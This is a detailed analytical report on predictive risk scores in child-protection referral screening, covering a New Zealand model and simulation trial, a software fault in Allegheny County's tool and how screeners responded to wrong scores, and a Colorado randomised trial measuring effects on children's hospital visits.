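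To compare a model with these decisions, the researchers needed to know which children had really needed help. Ideally, a panel of experts would have read every file, but there were far too many. They also accepted the criticism that substantiated abuse is an unreliable measure on its own. So they looked at later events and counted a child as having an "estimated concern" if at least one of these happened within 24 months:

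1. The agency substantiated physical, sexual or emotional abuse, or neglect.
2. A local social worker recommended a family group conference, which is a formal meeting to agree on a plan for the child, or a written agreement with the family.
3. Somebody reported the child again, and staff screened that referral in.

A decision counted as correct if staff had screened in a child with an estimated concern or screened out a child without one. The researchers applied this test to 28,033 children under 15 from the first half of 2014, excluding those who already had an open case. Staff had screened in 63 percent of the children, and 49 percent had an estimated concern. By this measure, 60 percent of the decisions were correct.

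The researchers fitted the model to children reported in 2013. They tried four methods, which performed about equally well, and chose logistic regression because it used fewer variables. The 17 variables included the number of earlier referrals, neighbourhood deprivation, whether the child was on a benefit, and who made the report. The model's AUC was 0.75, close to those of the American models. Among the five percent of children with the highest predicted risk, 84 percent had an estimated concern, compared with 9 percent of those in the lowest five percent. In the middle of the ranking, about half did, so the model was least useful in the cases where staff were probably least sure.

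The model's threshold was set so that it screened in 63 percent of children, the same share as staff did. Its decisions were correct 66 percent of the time, six points more often than the staff's. That gain should be judged against a narrow possible range. Screening in 63 percent of these children at random would give about 50 percent correct decisions. The maximum is 86 percent, because only 49 percent of the children had a concern, so an agency that screens in 63 percent must screen in some needlessly. Staff were therefore about 10 points better than chance, and the model about 16. Over the half-year, the model would have screened in roughly 800 more children with a concern and about 800 fewer without one.

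All of this depends on estimated concern being a fair test, and Rea and Erasmus give several reasons why it may not be. If a worker puts a struggling family in touch with a community service and the problem goes away, nothing further enters the record, and a good decision counts as a mistake. The same happens if a violent partner moves out before the local office visits. The measure also depends on the agency's practice, since its staff decide whether to substantiate an allegation, hold a conference or screen in the next referral. And it counts problems over two years, while contact centre staff are supposed to look for immediate danger.

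Some of these flaws affect the comparison itself. A child whom staff screen in will usually meet a social worker, who may then record a concern. The decision to screen in can therefore help produce the outcome used to judge it (an effect of selective labels), which makes the staff look better than they were. The comparison also favours the model, because the researchers fitted it to estimated concern while the staff were trying to judge something else. The measure also includes repeat calls, which Allegheny's developers later dropped as a target because they were weak evidence of abuse, although the New Zealand version counts only those that staff screened in. The six points show that the model was better at forecasting these records, but it is much less certain that it was better at finding children in danger.

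### More Māori children screened in

The model would have changed which children the agency screened in. This table gives percentages for staff decisions first, then for the model's.

| Group | All children screened in | Children with a concern screened in | Children without a concern screened in | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63 → 63 | 73 → 79 | 53 → 47 | 60 → 66 |
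| Māori | 66 → 79 | 71 → 86 | 58 → 68 | 60 → 65 |
| New Zealand European | 75 → 70 | 78 → 80 | 70 → 57 | 57 → 63 |
| Pacific | 66 → 60 | 74 → 72 | 59 → 51 | 56 → 60 |

The share of Māori children screened in would have risen by 13 percentage points, while the shares of European and Pacific children would have fallen. Overall accuracy would have improved for each group, and the model would have screened in more of the Māori children with a concern. But it would also have screened in 68 percent of the Māori children without one, instead of 58 percent, so Māori children would have had more needless visits, while European children would have had fewer. Rea and Erasmus say that fewer children without a concern would have been screened in across all ethnic groups, which is wrong for Māori.

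The researchers offered two possible explanations for this, which the available data cannot separate. Staff may have been screening in too few Māori children and too many others. The figures offer some support for this, as staff screened in 75 percent of European children when 56 percent had an estimated concern, but 66 percent of Māori children when 61 percent had one. Alternatively, estimated concern may itself be skewed because the agency has watched Māori families more closely and so recorded more about them. In that case, the model would have added to the skew. Ethnicity was also missing from the records of 22 percent of the children reported in 2014, mostly in cases that staff had screened out, which makes any comparison between groups less certain.

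Leaving ethnicity out of the model did not prevent the shift. Adding it raised accuracy by only one point, because Māori ethnicity was related to the benefit records the model already used. An independent measure of harm would have helped, but the project had nothing like the hospital records that Allegheny's developers used to check their scores.

The question matters more because Māori children are already heavily over-represented in the system. They make up 27 percent of young people in New Zealand but 57 percent of referrals and 68 percent of those in care, according to *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety* (2026) by Aroturuki Tamariki, the system's independent monitor. The monitor attributes part of the over-representation to unmet needs and does not conclude that the agency should leave these families alone. The agency was slower to respond to urgent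 referrals about Māori children than to others, and a quarter of the Māori children reported in the past year had been reported at least ten times before. A score that counts earlier referrals would probably put many of these children near the top, but the agency already knows about them, and they seem to have lacked a timely response more than a warning.

Another objection, which better accuracy would not answer, is that Māori should have authority over data about Māori. When the government was drafting a charter for its use of algorithms in 2020, Te Mana Raraunga's *Submission on the Algorithm charter* (2020) found the draft's obligations to Māori unclear. Te Mana Raraunga, a network for Māori data sovereignty, asked why the draft did not refer directly to the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. It also asked how anyone would monitor the promise to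 "embed a Te Ao Māori perspective", meaning a Māori view of the world, and objected that agencies would be holding themselves to account. Data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* lists Oranga Tamariki as a signatory. The blogger johnielb reports in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* that Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, has since published its own model for governing AI and called for an urgent overhaul of the charter.

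Rea and Erasmus recommended talking to Māori academics and service providers before any use of the model. Consultation on a finished model comes too late for people who think Māori should decide whether a model scores their children at all.

### The Background Risk Indicator

To turn the model's output into something staff could use, the researchers next showed six designs to seven social workers, who preferred a picture of a speedometer. The researchers had also tried giving both a probability and a rank, but the workers did not agree on what the two together implied, so the researchers dropped the rank. Allegheny and Colorado made the opposite choice, and the main number there is a rank from 1 to 20. The New Zealand dial showed how many children in a group of similar children had an intervention or were screened in again within two years. Below 30 percent counted as low, 30 to 60 as medium,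 and above 60 as high.

The tool was named the Background Risk Indicator so that workers would not treat it as a verdict. Workers were trained to rely first on the "presenting information", which was what the caller or letter had reported. If that suggested very high risk, they were to send the case for a safety assessment whatever the indicator showed. Otherwise, a high reading meant they should "seriously consider" some action, a medium reading meant action was likely required, and a low reading meant possibly no action was required.

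The trial took place at the contact centre over two weekends in June 2016. The 54 participants were current or recent contact centre staff, including about half of the eligible current staff, and were paid double time. Each decided 27 cases that the researchers had assembled from parts of real cases. Each case had a written referral and sometimes a short case history, and workers entered their decisions in an online survey that resembled the agency's software. The researchers used three cases to measure how readily each worker screened cases in. The other 24 covered every combination of three levels of apparent danger (serious, possible and low) and three levels of the indicator.

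The researchers randomly divided the workers into two groups of 27. Workers first decided every case without the dial. For each of the 24 cases, one group then saw the dial and could revise their decisions, while the other group did not see it. The groups took turns, so each worker saw the dial 12 times. This design makes it possible to compare workers' decisions before and after seeing the dial, and to compare the final decisions of the group that saw it with those of the group that did not.

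| Danger apparent from the referral | Indicator | Decisions changed | Difference in screen-in rate from the control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious | High | 6% | 0 points |
| Serious | Medium | 4% | 0 points |
| Serious | Low | 2% | 0 points |
| Possible | High | 24% | +13 points* |
| Possible | Medium | 10% | +7 points |
| Possible | Low | 21% | −7 points |
| Low | High | 19% | +26 points* |
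| Low | Medium | 28% | +19 points* |
| Low | Low | 11% | −5 points |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Workers changed 96 decisions, about 15 percent of those in which they saw the dial. All but two of the changes went in the direction the researchers expected. A quarter of the workers changed none of their 12 decisions, and only 13 percent changed four or more. Workers under 40 made about twice as many changes as older ones.

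A high indicator had more effect than a low one, though less than the table suggests. In the low-danger cases with a high indicator, workers changed only 19 percent of their decisions, so the indicator can't account for the full 26-point gap in screen-in rates. Some of that gap must have existed before workers saw the indicator, which can easily happen with two cases and groups of 27. Where the danger was possible and the indicator low, workers changed 21 percent of their decisions, but the screen-in rate was only 7 points lower than in the control group. They seem mostly to have chosen a slower response rather than closing the case. The wording of the training and workers' fear of closing the wrong case may partly explain why the low indicator had less effect.

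The researchers calculated the model's six-point advantage with the number of children screened in held constant. But workers who use the indicator mainly to add children will increase that number, and local offices will have more families to visit with the same staff. Rea and Erasmus recognise the risk that overall rates would rise.

No worker made an "unsafe" change, but the definition was narrow. It covered only cases that the worker first thought needed a response within 24 or 48 hours and then moved to 20 days or longer, or out of the formal process. Five smaller downgrades counted as safe, including two from 24 hours to seven days. The result is reassuring about obvious emergencies, where almost no workers heeded a low reading, but it is weaker evidence about serious cases that do not look serious at first.

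The indicator also did not make workers systematically more consistent. Before seeing it, they often disagreed about the same case, partly because some were consistently readier than others to screen cases in. How readily workers screened in the three calibration cases explained 16 percent of the variation in their screen-in rates on the other cases. The lack of change is not very surprising if a few workers follow the indicator and most leave their decisions alone.

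The trial could not show whether any of the changes were improvements. The cases were composites, so there were no real children whose later outcomes could be checked. The researchers also assigned the readings, using a cut-down version of the model and some judgment, so that each level of danger appeared with each level of the indicator. A worker who switched from screening out to screening in because of a high reading was following the training, but there was no true answer to whether the child needed help. The researchers summed up the results as "safe and expected", but this describes compliance with the training and does not mean that children would be safer.

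A simulation can show whether staff understand a display, whether they ignore it in an emergency, and in which direction they tend to change their decisions when they use it. Because the researchers controlled what each group saw, they could attribute these differences to the indicator with more confidence than an office that simply installs the tool. The sizes of the differences are less reliable, because participants could not question a caller or consult a colleague, and their choices did not affect a real family. Rea and Erasmus point out that asking participants for a decision before showing them the dial may also have made them reluctant to revise that decision. But this order keeps the worker's first judgment independent, so an agency might reasonably accept the smaller effect.

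Neither the accuracy test nor the trial could show that staff and the model did better together. The accuracy test used later events in real children's lives, but it compared staff alone with the model alone. The trial studied staff and the model together but didn't include any later events.

### What the workers said

The researchers surveyed the participants and then ran eight focus groups. Most workers said they understood the indicator, and 91 percent thought the training had prepared them well or very well. Of the 35 who commented on using it, 46 percent were positive, 37 percent neutral and 17 percent negative. The most common remark, from 11 people, was that the indicator had confirmed their decision. That may be less valuable than it sounds, since the worker and the score drew on much of the same history.

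Others found the indicator useful when they were "sitting on the fence". One worker had decided to take no action on a referral because it concerned a custody dispute that was already before the Family Court. The worker changed that decision after seeing a high reading, even though nothing in the referral supported involvement. Rea and Erasmus note that this went beyond the agency's rules for screening. Whether it was a mistake depends on the child's situation, since the indicator might have prompted a second look at a family in trouble or led the agency into a dispute where it had no role.

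Another exchange concerned a baby left in a car while her mother fell asleep on the couch. After seeing a low score, one worker moved the case from a formal assessment to voluntary support from a community service. A colleague kept the assessment because they had read too often about babies dying in cars. The second worker was considering the danger of this particular act, which the score did not take into account, so it is hard to see why the low score should have mattered much.

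Workers were aware of this limit. The researchers included a case with a high indicator but a history showing that the family had changed a great deal, and many workers chose a less urgent response because the model could not account for the change. Some also distrusted the records. One described a mother who says her partner has moved out, when a visit to the house would find his work boots still there. The agency's database may contain only what she said. Workers wanted to see which factors were behind a score, and some disliked the use of benefit records, which they saw as labelling poor families.

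The researchers left ethnicity out of the model as a safeguard against discrimination and did not foresee the reaction. When they explained the decision in training, some workers took it to mean that the tool ignored cultural differences, and one suggested that it might be reliable only for Pākehā (European) families. Using ethnicity to raise a child's score would be hard to defend, but a model that leaves it out can still score children wrongly when the same record means different things in different families.

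### The position in 2026

Rea and Erasmus thought the results were good enough to work towards using the tool, but listed much to do first, including better data, privacy and ethics assessments, more preventive services and further work on the Māori finding. The agency doesn't appear to have gone ahead. In mid-2018, when 14 government agencies described their algorithms for data.govt.nz's *Algorithm assessment report*, Oranga Tamariki used no operational algorithms in its decisions. It relied on a case management system and professional social work practice, and used data for research, forecasting and performance reports.

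The most recent official evidence is a letter of 12 June 2026, in which Oranga Tamariki (2026) answered a request about its plans for AI. It listed seven systems that it had introduced or was introducing, none of which produces a risk score or flag for a child. They include general office assistants, tools for cybersecurity and programming, and software that makes documents accessible. The closest to casework is an assistant that helps staff find policy guidance, which it planned to pilot that month.

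The letter does not completely rule out a predictive flag in live use. The request was about AI, and an agency might not count a simple logistic regression as AI. Oranga Tamariki also said it was investigating other AI projects for the 2026/27 financial year. But neither document shows a predictive flag in live use, or any rule that staff must review one. On this evidence, social workers in New Zealand still screen referrals without a computed risk score, and the country has not adopted the tool tested in the 2016 trial.

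## Whether workers notice when a displayed score is wrong

The New Zealand trial had no true answers to check workers' changes against. A software fault in Allegheny County made a partial check possible. From August 2016, when the county launched its screening tool, until February 2019, screeners saw many scores that differed from the ones the model should have given. They were screening real families and did not know about the fault, and the county could later work out the correct scores.

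### How the scores went wrong

The tool fetched its inputs from the county's databases while the screener was still handling the referral. Some of these queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could count no earlier referrals for a parent who had four. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that programmers had written some variables to search the tables where data end up later in the process, instead of the temporary tables that hold the data during screening. The county does not connect this mistake to the zeros, but it is a likely cause because it would produce them.

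In a 2022 paper with the same main title as their 2020 study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted the errors by comparing each displayed score with a corrected score that the county later computed from the proper inputs. They did the same for the "mandatory screen-in" flag. The first version of the tool attached this flag to a referral if any child's removal score was 18 or more, but a supervisor could still approve a decision to screen out.

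| | Displayed score too low | Displayed score correct | Displayed score too high | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rightly absent | 3,820 | 1,730 | 2,506 | 8,056 |
| Flag wrongly absent | 1,682 | 223 | 53 | 1,958 |
| Flag wrongly shown | 1 | 7 | 33 | 41 |
| Flag rightly shown | 333 | 498 | 60 | 891 |
| All referrals | 5,836 | 2,458 | 2,652 | 10,946 |

Only 22 percent of the displayed scores were exactly right, while 53 percent were too low and 24 percent too high. Most errors were small, and only 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points. The flag was missing from more than two thirds of the referrals that should have had it. The flag could be wrong even when the displayed score was right, because the flag depended only on the removal score, while the displayed score was the higher of the removal and re-referral scores.

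Before launch, the county tested the system by comparing its scores with the researchers' own scores for people in historical data. That test could not have revealed this kind of fault, because the final tables are already full in historical data. The errors also looked like ordinary scores. For the first four months, the tool displayed a 0 for newborns, on a scale that starts at 1. The county fixed that by the end of November 2016, but the hidden zeros continued for two more years.

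Screeners noticed that individual scores looked odd. In February 2017, consultants evaluating the launch for the county surveyed 18 of its 21 screeners. Thirteen said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, and two said this happened a moderate amount of the time, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). Screeners mostly blamed the tool's inability to account for a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping. They knew the tool had limits, so they probably took a wrong score as another example of those limits rather than as a calculation error. They told a supervisor, checked the data themselves or contacted technical staff, but the fault persisted.

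The workers did not detect the fault. They could still have made the right decision about a family by relying on what else they knew, and researchers have been able to test whether they did.

### A natural experiment on overrides

Override counts alone do not show whether the screener or the score was right. But the fault caused some referrals to display the same score even though their corrected scores differed. Suppose two groups of referrals all display a 13, but the corrected score is 13 for the first group and 18 for the second. Screeners who follow only the displayed score will treat both groups alike. If screeners screen in the second group more often, they must be using other information.

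An agency could not ethically show staff false scores on purpose, because the children involved might be in danger. When wrong scores are displayed by accident, researchers can look for both forms of automation bias. A worker makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a screener might close a serious referral because its score was wrongly low. An error of commission is acting because of a false warning, such as sending an investigator to a family whose score was wrongly high. An override that avoids either error is called a corrective override.

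In the original *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used 11,802 referrals containing 27,575 records of individual children. They left out referrals with no score and those where screeners had no choice, such as allegations of bodily injury or sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate.

### Screeners caught many scores that were too low

When the displayed score was 11 to 15, screeners screened in almost 60 percent of referrals whose corrected score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened services for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families they visited.

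The result was similar for the most serious errors. Screeners sent investigators to referrals that should have carried the mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

These findings also change how to interpret the county's override figures. Staff screened in about 30 percent of referrals with the lowest displayed scores, which the county cited as a sign that the score did not dictate decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in very few of the referrals with the lowest corrected scores. Many apparent overrides of low scores must therefore have been cases in which the displayed score was wrong and the decision matched the corrected one. An auditor who had only the displayed scores would have counted these decisions as disagreement with the model.

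The most likely explanation is that screeners had seen the records themselves. In interviews before the launch, they told Hornby Zeller Associates that they checked the child welfare case system for every referral, so they could still see a family's earlier referrals when the calculation wrongly used a zero. Some also searched the county's wider data warehouse for nearly every report, but others did so for fewer than half, and a search usually took 10 to 15 minutes. This suggests that screeners could more easily make up for missing child welfare history than for, say, missing behavioural health records, although neither study separates the two.

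Screeners seem to have done most of their checking before the score appeared. More than 60 percent of those surveyed rarely or never searched further after seeing a high score, mainly because they had already searched or knew that the score used the same data. A screener who has just read about six earlier referrals can discount a low score without suspecting a fault.

### Scores that were too high were harder to catch

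Below the top band, screeners treated referrals with scores that were too high much like those with correct scores. They seem to have been more sceptical of the flag, screening in 66 percent of all referrals that displayed it but 57 percent of those that displayed it in error.

This difference has attracted attention because screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged referral, so they had to make an effort to be right. But the difference could easily be chance. The 2022 sample contained only 41 wrongly flagged referrals. If the 2020 sample had about the same number, the 57 percent represents some 23 referrals, and the margin of error runs from about 42 to 72 percent, which includes 66 percent. The result for scores that were too low is much more reliable, because it comes from thousands of referrals.

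To explain the asymmetry, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) suggest in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that staff may find underestimates easier to detect, or may worry more about missing a child in danger than about visiting a family needlessly. They also cite a laboratory study in which people tended to move their predictions towards a machine's advice, which could make staff less likely to depart from an overestimate.

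The type of error probably contributed too. A false zero usually lowers a score by leaving out an alarming record, which the screener can still see. It can raise a score only if the missing item would have lowered it, as public benefits sometimes did in the first version of the tool. The county reported that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. To catch such an error, a screener would have to realise that the score left out something mildly reassuring, which is far less conspicuous than a string of old referrals.

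### What the regression added

The comparisons in the 2020 study did not adjust for differences between referrals. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 23,626 referrals from before and after the launch. In simplified form, it was:

log-odds of screening in = a + b·(corrected score) + c·(displayed score too low) + d·(displayed score too high) + e·(flag wrongly shown) + f·(flag wrongly absent) + controls

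The model's controls included the month, the individual screener and the type of allegation, and it allowed the effect of the corrected score to change after the launch. It compared referrals with the same corrected score, whereas the 2020 study mostly compared referrals with the same displayed score. If screeners had simply followed the displayed score, c and f would be negative, and d and e positive.

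The figures below express the estimates as odds relative to referrals with the same corrected score whose score was displayed correctly. A positive result means the county opened services or reopened an earlier case after the investigation.

| Error in the display | Odds of screening in | Odds of a positive result, if screened in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score too low | 1.70 | 2.76 |
| Score too low, flag wrongly absent | 1.36 | 3.13 |
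| Score too high | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Score too high, flag wrongly shown | 2.45 | 0.29 |

Screeners were more likely to screen in a referral whose displayed score was too low than an equally risky one with a correct score. This rules out blind following, but a wrongly low score should not make screeners more likely to investigate. The pattern seems to have arisen because the errors were not random. A false zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is zero, so the fault mainly lowered the scores of families with a lot on file. Fogliato and colleagues could predict the size of the error from other data about the referral much better than by guessing. The families with underestimated scores were probably at even higher risk than their corrected scores indicated. The regression can therefore show that screeners used other information, but not how much of the error they corrected.

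When scores were too high, screeners were slightly more willing to investigate, but the visits were no less justified. When a flag was wrongly shown, however, the odds of screening in were more than twice as high and the odds of a positive result were less than a third as high, as one would expect from errors of commission. The researchers describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias. With 41 referrals, the increase in screening in did not meet their threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.01), so the evidence for it is tentative.

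This is consistent with the 57 percent in the earlier study. That figure compares wrongly flagged referrals with all flagged referrals, most of which were riskier. The regression compares wrongly flagged referrals with unflagged ones of the same risk. A false flag may well have led screeners to investigate more often than they would have without a flag, but less often than they did with a true one.

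### Experienced screeners did not clearly do better

By 2019, many of the county's screeners had never done the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and at least 300 after it, with 16 junior screeners, who had started after the launch and each handled at least 300. Another 49 screeners were temporary or occasional staff. The three groups saw similar distributions of scores and similar shares of errors.

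Junior screeners followed the displayed score a little more closely than senior screeners did. After adjusting for the details of the referral, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in the chance that a junior screener would screen the referral in, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners. Junior screeners also screened in fewer referrals overall, by nearly 10 percentage points at the bottom of the scale and about 4 at the top. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, which may explain part of this gap.

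The researchers compared how senior, junior and temporary staff handled the fault, using 12,981 referrals without a displayed flag. When the displayed score was too low, senior screeners were 13.8 percentage points more likely to screen the referral in than when the same score was correct, compared with 14.8 points for junior screeners and 14.0 for temporary staff. The differences between the groups are well within what chance could produce. Senior staff had learned the job without a score, but this does not appear to have given them an advantage.

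However, the study could easily have missed a small advantage. By the estimates above, a score five points too low would reduce a senior screener's chance of screening in by about 4 percentage points and a junior's by about 5.5. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is no larger than the uncertainty in the figures for each group, but over thousands of referrals it would still affect some children.

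One result hints that experience helped when scores were too high. When a senior screener handled a flagged referral with an overestimated score, supervisors were about 5 percentage points less likely to approve an investigation. There was no such drop for junior or temporary staff, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, senior screeners may be better at persuading a supervisor that a referral does not need a visit.

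### The yardstick is another score

All of these studies define a wrong score as one that differs from the corrected score. The corrected score is still only the model's estimate of removal or re-referral, so a screener can agree with it and be wrong about the child. For example, if a neighbour had made a series of false reports and the fault hid them from the displayed score, a screener who screened the family in because of those reports would appear to have made a good correction.

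The outcome of the investigation is a better test, but it is only partly independent. Investigators did not see the score, but they did have the family history that screeners had gathered, and a long history may have made them more willing to open services. The high rate of services among underestimated referrals shows that the corrected scores contained real information, but it is better evidence about that group as a whole than about the screeners' choices within it. To judge whether screeners picked the right families from the group, we would need to know what happened to the roughly 40 percent in the middle band whom they screened out.

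Another problem is that the county computed the corrected score later, when the records were more complete. Some mismatches arose because staff had since changed who counted as the alleged perpetrator, or had learned more about the adults. Investigations produce this kind of information, so screening a referral in could have raised its corrected score and made the original look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected these changes to matter less than the false zeros, and the changes are unlikely to explain errors of 12 points. They could explain some of the small errors, and would mostly make screeners seem better at noticing errors than they were.

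The underlying records had errors too. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reports that in April 2022 the county told another research team, which had used data on the same tool, that one of its identifiers sometimes covered more than one child. The team did not have the county's improved identifier when it wrote its original paper.

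Screeners who can disregard a faulty score may not be able to improve on a correctly calculated one. The fault gave them an unusually large advantage because they could see records that the calculation had missed. When the score works, they have only the call and their own judgment to add. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. Bail decisions differ from child protection in many ways, so neither this finding nor the Allegheny results show whether screeners make better or worse decisions when they override correct scores.

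How much the screeners relied on the score is also uncertain. People who ignored it completely would pass most of these tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the screeners did use it, because the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent among referrals whose corrected score called for a flag. They saw no policy change at the time that could explain the rise, but the evaluation by Hornby Zeller Associates describes one. When the county introduced the tool, it also began asking screeners to rate each referral's risk and safety and to recommend a decision. Previously, they had only gathered information for the supervisor. The new duties could have made screeners pay more attention to family history even without a score. This would also help explain why they investigated referrals with a missing flag about as often as those that displayed it.

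### Whether staff trained with the tool would do as well

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought three conditions had probably helped screeners notice wrong scores. Screeners could still open the original records, they had time to read them, and many had learned to make these decisions without a score. The researchers wondered whether screeners hired later would do as well.

The best evidence on this comes from the junior screeners, and it is fairly encouraging. But the period Cheng and Chouldechova used to study the errors ended in July 2018, so these screeners had at most two years' experience with the tool. They also worked beside senior colleagues, who handled two fifths of all referrals, and could have picked up the habit of reading the file first from them. An office where nobody has worked without a score may not pass on that habit. Child protection workers change jobs often, so ten years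 after the launch, Allegheny may have few screeners left who learned the work before the tool was introduced.

After the county repaired the fault, decisions followed the displayed score more closely. In 2019, each additional point on the scale was associated with a 1.9 percentage point increase in the chance of screening in, compared with 0.6 before. Staff may have become more dependent on the score, or the score may have begun to agree with the records they were already reading. The county had also introduced Version 2 about two months before the repair. That version took account of the type of allegation, which would bring the scores closer to screeners' own judgments even without the repair.

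Research from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to settle whether workers notice when a displayed score is wrong. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* reports that caseworkers detect and override erroneous outputs, but it is summarising earlier studies. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that workers with access to a score directed more investigations to children who were at higher risk for reasons the score did not capture. They were using their own information alongside the score, but the trial did not test how they would respond to a faulty score.

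Showing staff the inputs behind a score might help them catch this kind of fault. A screener who saw "earlier referrals: 0" next to a file containing six would notice the mismatch and could report the specific error. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the same display could do harm if screeners trusted the summary and stopped opening the file, because a false zero would then distort their judgment as well as the score. An agency could find out which happens without risk to any family by giving new staff composite cases, as the New Zealand researchers did, and deliberately making some scores wrong.

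## How access to a score changed investigations in a Colorado randomised trial

The Allegheny studies show how screeners treated incorrect scores. Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a large Colorado county to find out whether correct scores make children safer. The trial ran from 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022, with a final sample of 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. A separate trial in Douglas County, also in Colorado, started in February 2019 and lasted a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

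### Who had a score

The first time a family was referred, the software randomly assigned the household either to a group whose scores the screening team could see or to a control group whose scores stayed hidden. The children kept that assignment if somebody reported them again, which was common, since the average child appeared on slightly more than two referrals. Grimon and Mills could therefore follow two groups of children over many months, one with scores available throughout and one without. The Douglas County researchers had instead randomised teams by the day, so a family there could have a score on one referral and none on the next.

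The same workers handled both groups, often on the same morning. They worked in teams of about six, drawn from a pool of roughly 170. After someone read out the allegation, one member, usually the supervisor, typed the referral number into the tool. The screen listed each child's score if the family was in the score group. If it was a control family, no scores appeared and the note-taker wrote "No Score". The workers knew that families were assigned to the groups at random, and they followed the same routine for both, including checking the tool for scores.

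Nobody monitored whether the teams consulted the score, and nobody penalised them for ignoring it. The teams wrote the score down in 73 percent of cases where they could see it, about as often when it was high as when it was low. They probably used it more often than that, since a busy note-taker can forget to record it. The main results compare every child in the score group with every child in the control group, whether or not the team looked at the score, so they measure the effect of having access to it.

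The randomisation had some faults. In the first months, the software overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills left out. A repair in March 2021 caused two new problems. When a family included children from both groups, the software moved all of them to the score group, which affected 80 children in the sample. It also began to randomise children with no listed mother individually instead of as a family. Three such siblings had a one in eight chance of staying in the control group, because the software moved all three to the score group if any one of them was assigned to it. The analysis adjusts for the size of these sibling groups, and the two groups' backgrounds differed no more than would be expected by chance.

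The sample also leaves out about a third of the children the software randomised, mostly because a sibling was already in the trial or their referral did not go to an ordinary team meeting. The software could not score most emergencies or evening calls in time. The results therefore apply to routine referrals, where a team has a real choice.

### Measuring harm with hospital records

Since an agency's decisions help to create its own records, Grimon and Mills instead matched the children to inpatient and emergency records from hospitals across Colorado up to June 2022. They counted six kinds of visit:

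- high-priority visits, meaning emergency, urgent or trauma admissions
- visits with an injury
- emergency visits that ordinary care should have prevented, such as for some asthma attacks
- visits for exposure to harmful substances
- visits in which hospital staff recorded maltreatment
- visits for intentional injury, which covers both assault and self-harm.

For each kind of visit, they took the child's count, subtracted the control group's average and divided by the control group's standard deviation. They then averaged the six results:

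harm index = average over the six kinds of (child's visits − control average) / control standard deviation

Finally, the researchers rescaled the index so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lower value is better for the child. They started counting 30 days after the referral because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an untreated problem, and such a visit does not suggest new harm.

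Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare events more weight, so one visit with a maltreatment code raises the index far more than one ordinary urgent visit. That seems right, but it also lets a small number of children strongly influence the average. A single visit can also count several times. For example, an emergency room visit for an arm broken in an assault counts as high-priority, as an injury and as intentional.

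The researchers had registered a list of hospital outcomes before the analysis but had not said how they would combine them, so the result could depend on the method. Most other reasonable methods give the same answer. An index with statistically chosen weights gives a p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if access had no effect) of 0.050, and one based on the main pattern shared by the six counts gives 0.045. The result weakens when each visit counts only once (p = 0.100), and it is not statistically significant when the index records only whether a child had any visit of each kind, rather than how many.

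### Fewer injuries, by an uncertain amount

These are the main estimates for the full sample in the February 2026 version of the paper.

| Outcome | Effect of access to the score | 90 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm index | −0.050 standard deviations (p = 0.046) | −0.091 to −0.009 |
| Injury visits per child | −0.034, or 21 percent fewer (p = 0.068) | −0.065 to −0.003 |
| Child reported again | −1.8 percentage points, from 61.2 percent | −5.1 to +1.5 |
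| Child removed from home | +0.3 percentage points, from 3.5 percent | −0.9 to +1.5 |
| Any hospital visit | −0.5 percentage points, from 41.2 percent | −3.3 to +2.3 |

Access to the score reduced the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations. The more usual 95 percent interval would run from a reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations to almost exactly zero. For injuries, the 90 percent interval runs from a fall of about 2 percent to a fall of about 40 percent, and a 95 percent interval would include no effect. This is fairly good evidence that access helped children, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

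The 2025 version reported a larger fall in injury visits, of 29 percent. In the abstract, Grimon and Mills gave this figure alongside the full sample of 4,681 children, but they calculated it from only the 3,431 referred in the first year of the trial. Leaving out the later children was sensible, because those who joined late had only a few months in which a hospital visit could appear in the data. On 30 March 2022, the county also opened the tool for every referral, including those about control children, which would have blurred the difference between the groups. But the registered plan had not mentioned a first-year sample. The 2026 version uses all the children and adds substance exposure to the original five parts of the harm index. It estimates a fall in the index of 0.050 standard deviations, compared with 0.061 in the 2025 version, and a fall in injury visits of 21 percent.

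Some of that drop is expected because the added children had little follow-up, so the effect over a full year could be larger than 21 percent. The lower figure is still safer to quote because it doesn't depend on a choice of sample that the researchers hadn't committed to in advance.

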